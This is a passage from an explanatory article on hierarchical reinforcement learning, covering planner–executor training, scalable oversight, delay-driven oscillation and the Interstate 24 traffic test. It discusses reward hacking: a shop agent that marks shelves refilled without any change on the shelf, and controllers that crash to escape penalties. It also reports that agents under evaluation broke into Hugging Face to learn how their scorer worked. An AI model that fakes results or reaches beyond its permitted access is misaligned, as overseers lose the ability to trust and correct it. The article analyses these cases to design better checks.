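Rewriting a record can't add results that the old robot never produced, so if only the new policy can steer a trolley round a corner, no old record will include it. The developers of a shop planner would also need another way to generate candidate subgoals, because theirs are sentences, while HIRO's are positions, which are easy to vary at random.

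### Training as if the robot were already perfect

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), developed by Levy and colleagues, trains the planner as if the executor could already reach any nearby subgoal. If the trolley moved 2 metres, HAC rewrites the record as an instruction to push it 2 metres, even if the executor's current policy would respond to that instruction differently. The rewritten record doesn't depend on the executor, so it remains usable after every update.

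HAC's planner receives −1 for each subgoal until the robot reaches the overall goal, which favours short routes. If the robot never gets there, every record shows −1 and the planner learns very little. HAC also copies the records and replaces the overall goal in the copies with a place the robot did reach, so that at least one copy shows a success.

With these changes, the planner learns only about subgoals close enough for the robot to have reached them. Its value estimates for distant subgoals are guesses, and if one is too high, the planner may keep issuing a subgoal that the robot cannot reach. HAC therefore tests some of the subgoals. During a test, the executor follows its current policy with no random variation. If it does not reach the subgoal within its limit of H steps, the planner receives a reward of −H.

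With a limit of 5 steps, a subgoal the robot can never reach produces only penalties, so its value estimate settles at −5. Suppose the robot can't reach another subgoal yet but could with more skill. If the rewritten records alone would give that subgoal a value of −2, and one record in ten is a failed test, the estimate is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The planner will slightly prefer easier subgoals until the robot improves and the penalties stop. *Curious Hierarchical Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this effect as an automatic curriculum.

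In simulation, Levy and colleagues found that systems with three levels learned better than those with two, and that both learned better than systems with one. HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. The team attributes this to HIRO evaluating subgoals using the current executor, which means its planner may have to wait for the executor to become competent. But HAC also rewrites the overall goal and HIRO doesn't, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

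*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found the opposite on a U-shaped maze, where HIRO-style rewriting worked better than HAC-style rewriting when averaged over five runs, so neither approach is better on every task.

HAC's rewriting could also hide damage in a shop. Suppose the planner sets a goal of six jars on a shelf, and the robot places four and drops two. If the records describe only what is on the shelf, the rewritten record shows a goal of four jars, fully met. The planner can learn about the broken glass only if the state or the reward includes it.

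### Giving the planner a share of the executor's reward

HIRO and HAC change the planner's data. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, change its objective instead. When a subgoal leads to a poor result, an ordinary planner can't tell whether the subgoal was a bad idea or the executor failed to carry it out. Their planner maximises

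planner's return + λ × executor's return

where the executor's return measures how well it achieves its subgoals, and λ sets how much that counts. The training program calculates how a small change in each subgoal would affect the executor's return and adjusts the planner accordingly. Subgoals that the executor can't achieve become less attractive even before the planner has seen their effect on the whole task.

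The team tested this in simulation over ten training runs. When a four-legged robot collected apples, the best return rose from 3.04 with an ordinary two-level system to 4.10. When automated cars had to smooth out stop-and-go waves on a highway, the return rose from 3,852 to 4,546. The executor's behaviour also changed less from one update to the next, so the planner had less change to adapt to.

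These tests used small values of λ, between 0.005 and 0.02. Kreidieh and colleagues found that larger values slowed the early stages of training and that very large ones could stop it completely.

In the shop, too large a λ would bring back the original problem. Suppose the planner's own reward is the value per minute, and the executor earns one point per completed job. Refilling then scores 1.0 + 0.1λ and straightening scores 0.475 + 0.475λ. The two are equal when λ is 1.4. Above that, the planner goes back to straightening jars, even though every job now has the right price. (This figure isn't comparable with the team's values, because the units of reward are different.)

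### A reward for progress, minus the distance left

*MATCH* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar balance to robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as going down a hallway and stopping by a door. The planner uses the directions and camera images to pick a target on a map that it builds along the way. The executor receives a depth image and the target's distance and bearing, but not the directions. It moves in steps of 25 centimetres, and an attempt succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the right place.

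For each target, the planner's reward is

(new progress along the correct route − distance left to the target) / length of the route

with both distances in metres. At the end of the attempt, the planner also earns a reward for success, for a short path and for staying close to the correct route. Progress counts each stretch of the route only once, in order and in the right direction, so the robot can't earn more by walking back and forth.

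Suppose the planner is choosing among three targets. The figures are in metres, before dividing by the length of the route.

| Target | Progress | Distance left | Progress minus distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m ahead, and the robot reaches it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 m ahead, and the robot stops 2 m short | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 m ahead through a narrow doorway, and the robot gets stuck after 1 m | 1 | 5 | −4 |

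If the reward counted only progress, the narrow doorway would score the same as the nearby target, so the reward for that step wouldn't discourage the planner from choosing the doorway. If the reward only subtracted the distance left, the nearby target would always score highest. The combined reward favours the target 6 metres ahead that the robot can nearly reach.

Before choosing a target, the planner also receives the executor's value estimates for 16 points around each possible target, and it can move the target by up to a metre. Afterwards it receives information on whether the executor reported arriving, how much of its time limit the executor used, how often it bumped into something and how far from the target it ended up.

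Ye and colleagues trained the system in three stages because an untrained executor never reaches its targets and an untrained planner sends the executor to arbitrary places.

1. The planner and executor learn separately. The planner learns from recorded examples to connect the directions with places on the map. The executor first imitates the shortest paths in the simulator and then improves through reinforcement learning.
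2. The developers freeze the executor. The planner learns to imitate a teacher's choices while this executor carries out its own.
3. Both levels learn by reinforcement from the same attempts. After every 128 attempts, the training program updates both and discards the data.

Because MATCH discards the data, it needs no rewritten records, but it uses many attempts. The third stage ran for 4,000 rounds, or 512,000 attempts. If each attempt took one minute, a single real robot would need almost a year of continuous driving to complete them.

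On the more difficult of two simulated benchmarks, MATCH succeeded in 67.7% of attempts, compared with 62.3% for the same group's earlier system, which had a fixed controller in place of a learning executor. On the easier benchmark the difference was only 0.9 percentage points. The team then removed or changed one part at a time and measured success on the more difficult benchmark:

| Version of the system | Success (simulation) | Change in percentage points |
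|---|---|---|
| Full MATCH | 67.7% | – |
| No third stage | 61.8% | −5.9 |
| Hand-written executor | 64.3% | −3.4 |
| Learned executor, frozen after the first stage | 65.6% | −2.1 |
| Planner and executor take turns to learn | 67.0% | −0.7 |
| No reward for progress | 62.2% | −5.5 |
| No penalty for distance left | 65.5% | −2.2 |
| Only the reward at the end | 65.1% | −2.6 |
| Planner can't see the executor's value estimates | 66.1% | −1.6 |
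| Planner can't see earlier outcomes | 65.5% | −2.2 |
| Planner can't adjust the target | 64.8% | −2.9 |

Without the reward for progress, the third stage achieved almost nothing. The planner learned to set targets that the robot always reached, but progress was too slow to finish the task. This is the jar-straightening problem in a trained system. Removing the progress reward did more damage than any other change to the reward.

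Letting the executor continue to learn added 2.1 points, a modest gain for the extra complexity. Training the planner and executor in turns worked nearly as well as training them together but took about 200 hours instead of 120, because neither used the attempts collected during the other's turn. The paper doesn't report how much these figures varied between training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

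During the third stage, the planner first set targets too far away, and the remaining distance increased. It then set them closer, and moved them farther out again as training stabilized. The team also tested the system on a real wheeled robot, but only four times, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

### Should the planner stay frozen?

Two months earlier, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had made the opposite choice in *Beyond Flat Policies*. Their system, HiRoC, controls a robot arm through short written subgoals such as "lift the soup". The planner learns from labelled demonstrations and then stays frozen. The executor first practises following the same kind of subgoals, then improves through reinforcement learning.

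They give two reasons for freezing the planner. A single reward at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which level was at fault, so it is a poor basis for changing the planner. A planner that kept changing would also issue subgoals the executor hadn't practised. In their tests, when they skipped preparing the executor, the success rate started much lower and never fully caught up.

MATCH addresses each objection by rewarding the planner after every subgoal, updating both levels on the same attempts, and showing the planner what the executor can currently do. However, Ye and colleagues never tested a frozen planner with a learning executor, which is what HiRoC uses. The two systems also do different tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which training method is better.

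HiRoC averaged 93.5% on LIBERO, a group of simulated table-top tasks, compared with 91.0% for the best of ten other systems. It scores each attempt partly on the final result and partly on progress through the subgoals. On one set of tasks, Kong and colleagues tested what each part contributed:

| Version of the system | Success (simulation) |
|---|---|
| Full HiRoC | 96% |
| Scored only on the final result | 95.2% |
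| Scored only on subgoals | 4% |
| No planner | 92.6% |

The 4% result came from training on local success alone, but a misleading reward may not fully explain it. HiRoC's formula gives the subgoals very little weight. In an attempt with four subgoals and 200 steps, the final result has a weight of 1.02 and the subgoals 0.02. If the team kept that weight in this test, the subgoal reward may have been too weak on its own. HiRoC's real-robot test was a demonstration of a single task, with no success rate.

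Freezing the planner suits a shop where it already makes good choices. But if the planner tends to choose straightening jars, freezing it would preserve that tendency no matter how skilled the robots became.

### What people need to check at each level

People have to supply the values behind these rewards, but they can't watch a robot's whole day. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) study how well people can supervise by checking short pieces of behavior. If the planner assigns 20 jobs a day and each takes 30 movements, the day has 600 movements. Yan and Lipton assume that a person can reliably assess either the list of 20 jobs or the 30 movements within one job, but not all 600.

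When people give numerical scores, they need to score only the individual jobs. The scores add up to the value of the day, so the planner can learn which jobs to assign. The losses from badly executed jobs also add up, rather than multiply from one level to the next. But the scores have to be on a common scale. If a judge gives five out of five to both a perfectly straightened shelf and a perfect refill, it is measuring completion, and the planner could not learn that one job is worth ten times as much as the other.

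People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better. But Yan and Lipton prove that comparing attempts at the same job may not be enough to show which job the robot should do, however many comparisons people make. For example, a thousand comparisons between refills can identify the best way to refill a shelf, and a thousand more can identify the best way to straighten jars, without revealing whether the robot should refill or straighten. Somebody also has to compare plans, unless the jobs have enough features in common for comparisons within them to reveal the value of everything the planner could choose.

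A person comparing two plans needs to make some assumption about how well the robots will carry them out. Yan and Lipton consider two possibilities:

| What the person imagines | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The robots perform as they do now | The comparisons are unbiased | The person has to keep up with every change in the robots |
| The robots do every job perfectly | The person doesn't need to follow the robots' progress | The comparisons are biased while the robots still make mistakes |

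If the robots did every job perfectly, refilling would be worth 10 / 6 = 1.67 points a minute and straightening 0.5, so a person who assumes perfect execution will always recommend refilling. But if the robots currently succeed at only 20% of refills, refilling is worth 0.33 points a minute and straightening 0.475.

The bias shrinks as the robots improve, but this takes more data. The contribution of N comparisons of individual jobs to the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if people judge the robots as they are, and to 1/N^¼ if they imagine perfect ones. Halving that contribution would take 4 times as many comparisons in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

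The proofs also require a large bonus for finishing at the planner's subgoal. If each movement earns at most 1 point, a day can earn at most 600 points, and the bonus must be at least 1,200. An executor then can't gain by collecting points along the way and stopping in the wrong place. The planner can learn as if its subgoals will succeed, much as in HAC, so the results of its choices no longer shift as the executor learns.

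This works only if some policy can reach every subgoal with certainty, which isn't true of a robot working with slippery glass jars. The results are also purely theoretical, and they guarantee a good plan only among the subgoals that the designers provided. If nobody defined a subgoal for refilling, the planner couldn't choose it, however much checking it did.

### Executors that can change the record

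The shop's ordering agent raises a further problem because it works with records. If it can write to the stock database, it can mark a shelf as refilled without anything changing on the shelf. It might do this without intending to deceive, for example by updating the stock when the supplier confirms an order, days before the jars arrive.

Suppose the false entry takes 6 seconds and always succeeds. The planner is then credited with 10 completed jobs a minute, compared with 0.475 for straightening jars. Assigning each job the correct number of points makes the problem worse, because each false entry counts as a refill worth 10 points. The planner then earns 100 points a minute for false entries, compared with 1 for real refills.

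The difference in speed also skews the training data. In an hour, the software agent can add 600 entries while the robot attempts 10 refills. If the developers train the planner on a random sample of the log, more than 98% of the examples will come from the agent. Rewriting old records as HAC does wouldn't help, because it would treat the false entry as the state the agent had reached and turn it into an example of a perfectly executed subgoal.

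METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents under evaluation in July had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Robots can produce false successes too, as the judge experiments showed, but to do so they have to move something in front of a camera. Their mistakes are also harder to undo, because the owner can't restore a broken jar from a backup as she can a database. Software agents can change without the shop's developers updating them. If a supplier redesigns its website, the same order subgoal may start to fail overnight, and the planner's old records will be wrong.

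The owner can remove the easiest false success by preventing executors from writing the record that determines the planner's reward. A weight sensor under the shelf, which the ordering agent can't access, would show whether the jars had arrived. The planner would then receive its reward for the order only after the delivery, perhaps three days later.

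## How delay and update size make a learning planner oscillate

A planner that waits for the shelf sensor learns from choices it made three days earlier, and its late corrections can overshoot, as the jar orders did. A simple model has an exact limit on the size of a correction at each delay.

### Robots that follow an old report

Suppose the shop grows into a warehouse with two aisles and a fleet of robots. Let x be the number of jobs waiting in the first aisle minus the number waiting in the second. New jobs arrive equally in both aisles, so x changes only when the planner moves robots. Every minute, the planner reads a report that is d minutes old and moves enough robots to reduce the imbalance by k times the reported figure. The imbalance then follows

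x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

where k is the gain. Here are four versions, each of which starts after a long spell with 16 extra jobs in the first aisle:

| Minute | k = 1.5, current report | k = 0.5, report one minute old | k = 1, report one minute old | k = 1.5, report one minute old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | −8 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −16 | −32 |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | −16 | −20 |
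| 4 | 1 | −4 | 0 | 28 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2 | 16 | 58 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | −0.125 | 1 | 0 | −71 |

With a current report, a gain of 1.5 overshoots every time, but the imbalance still halves each minute. When the report is one minute old, the same gain makes the imbalance grow. Even a gain of 1, which corrects exactly the reported imbalance, then produces swings that never die out. In a real warehouse, the swings at a gain of 1.5 would stop growing once the planner was sending the whole fleet back and forth, and the robots would spend much of their time travelling.

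### The largest stable correction

With no delay, the equation becomes x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t). The imbalance shrinks if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2.

With a delay of one step, try a solution in which the imbalance is multiplied by some number λ at every step, so that x(t) = λᵗ. Substituting this into the equation gives

λ² − λ + k = 0

If k is at most 0.25, both solutions for λ are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the imbalance fades without changing sign. If k is larger, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, and the imbalance oscillates. The two solutions have equal magnitude and their product is k, so the size of the oscillation is multiplied by √k at each step and shrinks only if k is below 1.

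For longer delays, the limit is the gain at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Such a swing behaves like the height of a point moving round a circle. If the point turns by an angle ω per step on a circle of radius 1, it moves a distance of 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal the correction, k. The correction also has to point in the right direction although it is d steps late, and this requires ω = π/(2d+1) for the slowest such swing. The system is therefore stable if

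0 < k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

Matsunaga (1999) writes the same limit as a cosine in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* and credits it to Kuruklis and to Levin and May. Levin and May published their paper, *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), in a population biology journal.

| Delay in steps, d | Stable if k is below | No overshoot if k is at most | Length of a swing at the stability limit |
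|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 42 steps |

The jar orders had a delay of 2. Correcting the whole gap each evening meant a gain of 1, well above the limit of 0.618. Correcting a tenth of the gap meant a gain of 0.1, which was below even the stricter limit of 0.148.

The last column can help diagnose a problem. If reports are five minutes old and the robots surge from one aisle to the other and back about every 22 minutes, the planner is probably close to its stability limit.

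The stability limits assume a constant delay. When the delay varies, the limits for avoiding overshoot, dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹, are safer. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) shows that a gain below this limit keeps the system stable even if both the gain and the delay vary, as long as the delay never exceeds d and the planner keeps correcting. A developer whose reports are usually two minutes old but sometimes ten should therefore use the row for ten.

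Correcting one imbalance can also disturb another. Matsunaga derived the limit on the gain for two quantities when an excess of the first pushes the second down and an excess of the second pushes the first up. The limit is 2 cos((dπ + θ)/(2d+1)), where the angle θ describes the strength of these side effects. With a delay of one step (d = 1), the limit falls from 1 to 0.68 when θ is 30 degrees and to 0.35 when θ is 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, each correction affects only the wrong quantity, and no gain is small enough. If only one quantity influences the other, each gain only needs to stay below the ordinary limit.

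### Waiting for the last correction to show

Instead of lowering the gain, the planner could make one correction and then wait until a report shows its effect. With a delay of d minutes, it would act once every d + 1 minutes, and each correction would multiply the imbalance by 1 − k, just as if there were no delay. The limit on k is then 2 again, and a gain of 1 removes the imbalance in a single move. But with reports ten minutes old, the planner could take up to 20 minutes to respond to a new queue, because the queue might form just too late to appear in one report it acts on and be missed until the next.

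The planner could instead subtract the moves it has already ordered from each new report. In the example with a one-minute delay, it reads a report of 16 and orders a correction of 16. A minute later the report still shows 16, but the planner subtracts the correction under way and orders nothing more. This also restores the limit of 2, without any waiting, if the moves have exactly the expected effect. A software update that slows the robots would make the calculation wrong.

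### The same limit on learning

A learning program also corrects errors. In gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, the program measures how steeply the error rises as it changes each adjustable number, called a parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The step size sets how far they move. Near the best setting, the slope is the distance from that setting multiplied by the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For one parameter whose distance from its best value is θ,

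θ(t+1) = θ(t) − step size × curvature × θ(t)

This is the queue equation with no delay, and the gain is the step size multiplied by the curvature. Learning is therefore stable if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature.

If the curvature is 4, the limit is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, an error of 10 becomes −6, then 3.6, then −2.2. With the same update rule and data but a step size of 0.6, an error of 10 becomes −14, then 19.6, then −27.4.

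Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, gives the standard proof for a whole network. If L is the largest curvature in any direction, then after one step of size α

new error ≤ old error − α(1 − αL/2) × (length of the slope)²

so the error falls whenever α is below 2/L. The steepest direction sets the limit for all of them. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, the step size must stay below 0.02, and the error in the flatter direction then shrinks by less than 2% per step. Calculating L for a large network while a robot is working takes too much computation. Lippi suggests capping it through the design of the network and using cheaper estimates during operation.

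The limit is lower when the slope is calculated from old results. If the developers update the planner every night but the reward for an order arrives three days late, d is 3, and the step size multiplied by the curvature must stay below 0.445 instead of 2. A step size that worked well when the planner learned from immediate task marks could therefore make it oscillate after the switch to the shelf sensor.

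### Letting the robots settle first

Delay can also come from the executors' own learning, because they take time to adapt to what the planner asks. Suppose the planner asks the robots to work too fast. Let x be the excess in the requested pace and y the excess in the pace at which the robots actually work. Each night, retraining closes a fraction a of the gap between the two, and the planner lowers its request by k times the excess it sees in the robots:

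x(t+1) = x(t) − k y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + a (x(t) − y(t))

Substituting a solution of the form λᵗ again gives λ² − (2 − a)λ + 1 − a + ka = 0. The roots are real, and the system does not oscillate, only if k is at most a/4. To avoid overshooting, the planner must therefore correct at most a quarter as strongly as the robots do.

If the robots close 40% of the gap each night, that limit is 0.1. The planner reaches the right pace much sooner with k at 0.1 than with k at 0.8. At 0.1, a request that starts 10% too fast is less than 1% too fast after 16 nights. At 0.8, the same request is almost 13% too slow by the fourth night, and the swings take about 55 nights to shrink to a tenth of their size.

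This is time-scale separation applied to learning. Vivek Borkar set out general conditions for it in 1997, in his theory of two-time-scale stochastic approximation. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis later used the idea to analyse actor-critic methods, in which one part of a program estimates values quickly while another changes the policy slowly. Both levels learn from noisy data, but the slower level's step size shrinks faster. For example, if the executor's step size after n updates is 1/n^0.6 and the planner's is 1/n, the executor's is 16 times larger after a thousand updates and 250 times larger after a million, so the separation keeps growing.

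The proofs need assumptions that a working shop is unlikely to meet:

| Assumption | How a shop can break it |
|---|---|
| Step sizes shrink towards zero | The planner has to keep learning, so the developers keep the step size fixed |
| For any fixed planner, the executor settles on one behaviour | A neural network can settle on different behaviours, depending on where its training started |
| The environment stays the same | Suppliers change their jars, and grippers wear out |
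| Random errors average out to zero | A judge can make the same mistake every time |
| The learned numbers stay within bounds | Nothing in an ordinary training program guarantees this |

With a fixed step size, even a stable system can only fluctuate near the right answer. After a thousand updates on the shrinking schedule, however, the planner's step size would be 0.001, so it would barely adjust if a supplier replaced glass jars with plastic ones.

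Separation isn't always necessary. The navigation system MATCH trained both levels together and still improved in simulation. The theory guarantees convergence under certain conditions, but a system that doesn't meet them may still work.

### A network that changes its own situation

Developers could avoid these problems by training a network once and never changing it, but Lippi analyses why this can fail. Once the network controls the machine, the machine visits different states from those in the training data, and the network may be wrong about them.

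In one dimension, his formula for the resulting shift is

shift ≈ wrong push / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time step. If the network pushes 0.1 too hard at every step and half of each disturbance remains, the machine ends up 0.2 away from where it should be. If 95% remains, it ends up 2 away. A small error in the network can therefore move a sluggish machine a long way from the data on which the network trained.

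Lippi proposes letting the network keep learning under two conditions. First, for any fixed setting of the network, a separate baseline controller must bring the machine's motion back towards a single path. Second, the curvature L must have an upper limit, and the step size must stay below 2/L. The baseline controller then acts quickly while the network changes slowly.

Lippi tested this on a simple simulated model of one joint of a wearable robot. The joint has a stiffness term of 0.15x³, where x is its angle in radians. A small network with eight hidden units learned from 150 measurements, taken while the joint followed a wave that reached only 0.3 radians. At that angle the stiffness term is 0.004, so it barely affected the data. At 1 radian it is 0.15, about 37 times as large. He then commanded larger movements.

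He ran the simulation 100 times with different random noise. The fixed network lost control in 64 runs. The other 36 gave these averages:

| Controller | Average squared tracking error (simulation) |
|---|---|
| Baseline controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a fixed network | 0.122 |
| With a network that learns during use, with limited updates | 0.004 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
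| With a network that learns too fast, without limits | 19.3 |

The limited updates clearly did best, but the table leaves out the 64 runs that were hardest for the fixed network, so it gives no error for the learning network in those conditions. The average error for slow learning is also unreliable because the variance is 14. One failed run with an error of about 22 and 35 ordinary runs would produce roughly this average and variance.

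Lippi trained one network with a method designed to remove a known source of bias from the training data, but it still had a tracking error of 0.212 when he kept it fixed. An older type of adaptive controller, which adjusts a few numbers in a simple formula, had an error of 0.006, nearly as low as the learning network's.

The simulation doesn't fully meet the theory's conditions. A rough calculation from Lippi's numbers suggests that beyond about 1.1 radians, the stiffness makes two nearby paths move apart even with the baseline controller on. This breaks the first condition and may explain why a fixed network could lose control completely. Lippi acknowledges that checking the condition over the whole range of movement is impractical.

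He also replaced the limit on the step size with gradient clipping, which reduces any slope larger than 0.5 to 0.5 before the update. Clipping limits how far one update can move the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the network settles. Suppose the curvature is 10 and the step size is 0.5, so their product is 5, well above 2. A parameter that is 0.125 too high has a slope of 1.25, which clipping cuts to 0.5. The update moves the parameter down by 0.25, to 0.125 too low, and the next one moves it back up, so this small swing continues indefinitely.

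The study concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns to match known answers, and the controlled system was a single simulated joint with no planner above it. The results support limiting the size of updates during use, but they do not give a safe step size for a planner that learns from rewards.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public-road test of a central planner with learned local controllers. In November 2022, 100 automated cars drove among ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville and tried to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which cars slow down and speed up again without any obstacle.

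These waves are a feedback instability. A driver reacts late to the car ahead and brakes slightly too hard, so the next driver has to brake harder still. If each of 24 drivers amplifies a swing in speed by 3%, the swing doubles by the end of the line. One automated car that halves the swing would cancel that growth, which is why a small share of automated cars might be enough. If each driver amplified the swing by 10%, it would grow almost tenfold, and one such car would not be enough.

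The upper level, called the Speed Planner, was a conventional program that did not use reinforcement learning. It ran on a central server and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. The lower level was a controller in each car that used the car's own sensors. Some of these controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and others were hand-written.

The planner's main outside source of traffic data was INRIX, a commercial service that gave the average speed across all lanes for each stretch of about half a mile. New figures came every minute but were about three minutes old. According to earlier research that Lee, Wang and colleagues cite, the delay is usually three to five minutes and sometimes reaches ten. The 100 cars also reported their own speeds every second with almost no delay.

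Traffic is more complicated than two queues, but the equation shows why the range of delays matters. With one correction a minute, a gain of 0.3 is stable when the data are three or four minutes old but unstable when they are five minutes old. The Speed Planner therefore first estimated current traffic from the old INRIX data and the cars' fresh reports. The local controllers could also respond to the road without waiting for a new target.

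### Five versions of a driving reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the learned controllers. They wanted to reduce the traffic's total fuel use, but a car's choices can take hundreds of time steps to affect the cars behind it. They therefore rewarded the controller at every step and revised the reward formula four times.

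| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for strong acceleration or braking | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left very large gaps |
| 2 | A point for every step, and a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large | Cars still crashed, and most controllers increased fuel use |
| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 cars behind also counted, and training looked further ahead | No crashes. Miles per gallon for the group rose by 20%, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
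| 4 | A small penalty for the size of the gap, and the planner's target speed as an input | Reasonable gaps, and a 23% rise in miles per gallon |
| 5, used on the road | A penalty for departing from the planner's target speed, and control through the car's cruise-control settings | Reasonable gaps, and a 23% rise in miles per gallon |

In the first version, each step could only subtract points, so a car could avoid further losses by crashing, which ended the run. In the second, some controllers reduced their own car's fuel use but not that of the traffic as a whole. This stopped when the reward included the cars behind, but the team lengthened the training horizon at the same time, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

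Another potential weakness of the final reward is that it penalises a car for ignoring the planner's target even if that target is based on old data. The penalties for fuel use, acceleration and unsafe gaps counteract this, to a degree that depends on the weights.

When Jang and colleagues simulated free-flowing traffic, their controller for lower speeds cut fuel use by 25% to 29% but slowed the traffic by 28% to 34%. They therefore used a different controller above 60 miles per hour in the road test. In simulations with 4% of the cars automated, the two controllers together cut fuel use by about 17% to 23% when a wave passed through and by 3% at a bottleneck, but made almost no difference in free-flowing traffic.

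During training, only one automated car followed the lead car, which replayed a recorded drive, so the automated car could not change the traffic ahead of it. On the highway, automated cars could change the traffic that other automated cars met, which is the kind of shift that Lippi describes.

The cars used networks that had finished training in simulation. The team could use data from one day's test to choose the controllers for the next, so people handled the slowest loop. The experiment therefore tested a planner with learned executors, but not one that retrains itself on the results.

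### What the cameras could measure

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the tests took place during five morning rush hours in the week of 14 November. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic, including cars that were not part of the experiment.

In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used these recordings to study one automated car in one of the four lanes. They found that the car reduced swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles. This is direct evidence from a real highway, but the car used a hand-written control rule, so the result doesn't show that a learned controller would do the same.

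Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a circular track that also used a hand-written rule. After stop-and-go waves formed among 21 human drivers, one of the cars switched to automated control. The variation in speed fell by 50% to 80%, and fuel use by 20% to 40%. The track allowed a clear comparison of the same cars before and after the switch, but a closed circle with no lane changes is much easier to control than a highway.

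*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars in the 100-car test. This figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and because cameras record movement but not fuel, so any saving for the surrounding cars has to come from a model that estimates fuel use from speed and acceleration.

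It is also hard to know how traffic would have moved without the automated cars, because demand, weather and accidents vary from morning to morning. The camera system was completed only in October 2022, which left little time to record ordinary mornings for comparison. The cameras covered only about four miles, so they could miss a wave that the cars had merely delayed until it was out of view.

Researchers have since used the same cameras to study a different learned system. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a program that sets variable speed limits on Interstate 24 and uses recordings from a 4.2-mile stretch to assess how well it warns drivers of slower traffic ahead. That system influences traffic through human drivers, so its results can't show how much the 100 automated cars achieved.

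## How an adapting controller loses stability

Since the 1950s, engineers have built adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while the machine is running. An aircraft, for example, responds strongly to its tail surfaces in thick air and weakly in thin air, so no single setting suits both. An adaptive controller measures the response and changes its gains to match.

Most adapting controllers start from a formula for the machine with a few unknown numbers, such as the strength of an actuator (the motor or valve that carries out a command). The controller learns these numbers from its own results. Because there are so few, designers can often prove that the system will stay stable, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. But the proofs assume that the formula has the right form.

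### A goal that leaves no margin

The simplest method is to estimate the model's parameters and then calculate the best controller as if the estimates were exact. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) analyses it for linear systems with quadratic costs. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that when the model error is small, the performance loss grows with its square, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. They also construct a harmless-looking system for which the method fails.

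Their system can be pictured as the shop's orders. Suppose the shop has a fixed standing order and sometimes asks for extra jars. Let x₁ be the extra jars delivered yesterday, x₂ those delivered today, and u the number the ordering agent requests for tomorrow. Then

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [0; 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row of the matrix. The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which certain combinations of x₁ and x₂ grow or shrink each day, and the system is stable if they are all smaller than 1 in size. Here both are 0. If the agent stops ordering extra jars, both numbers are back to zero within two days.

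The owner wants steady deliveries, so the developers charge the agent (x₁ − x₂)² each day, which corresponds to the cost matrix [1 −1; −1 1]. The best policy is to order as many extra jars as arrived today, u = x₂. With this policy, the system becomes

x(t+1) = [0 1; 0 1] x(t)

with eigenvalues 0 and 1. If ten extra jars arrive once by accident, ten extra jars will arrive every day from then on, and the agent pays nothing for them.

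If the supplier delivers α jars for each extra jar ordered, the matrix becomes [0 1; 0 α], with eigenvalues 0 and α, so the system is unstable for any α above 1. When the supplier delivers 5% too many, ten extra jars become 20 after two weeks and 115 after 50 days. The instability is hard to detect early from the cost, because on the first day the deliveries differ by only half a jar.

The instability comes from the goal the developers chose. They asked for equal deliveries without specifying how large, and the best policy for that goal has no margin for error. A learning program that found this policy would have the same problem, however much data it had used.

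One repair is to charge for the extra jars themselves, by adding ε(x₁² + x₂²) to the daily cost. Each delivery z then counts twice, once as today's and once as yesterday's, so apart from the first day, the total cost is

Σ (z(t) − z(t−1))² + 2ε z(t)²

Setting the derivative with respect to z(t) to zero gives

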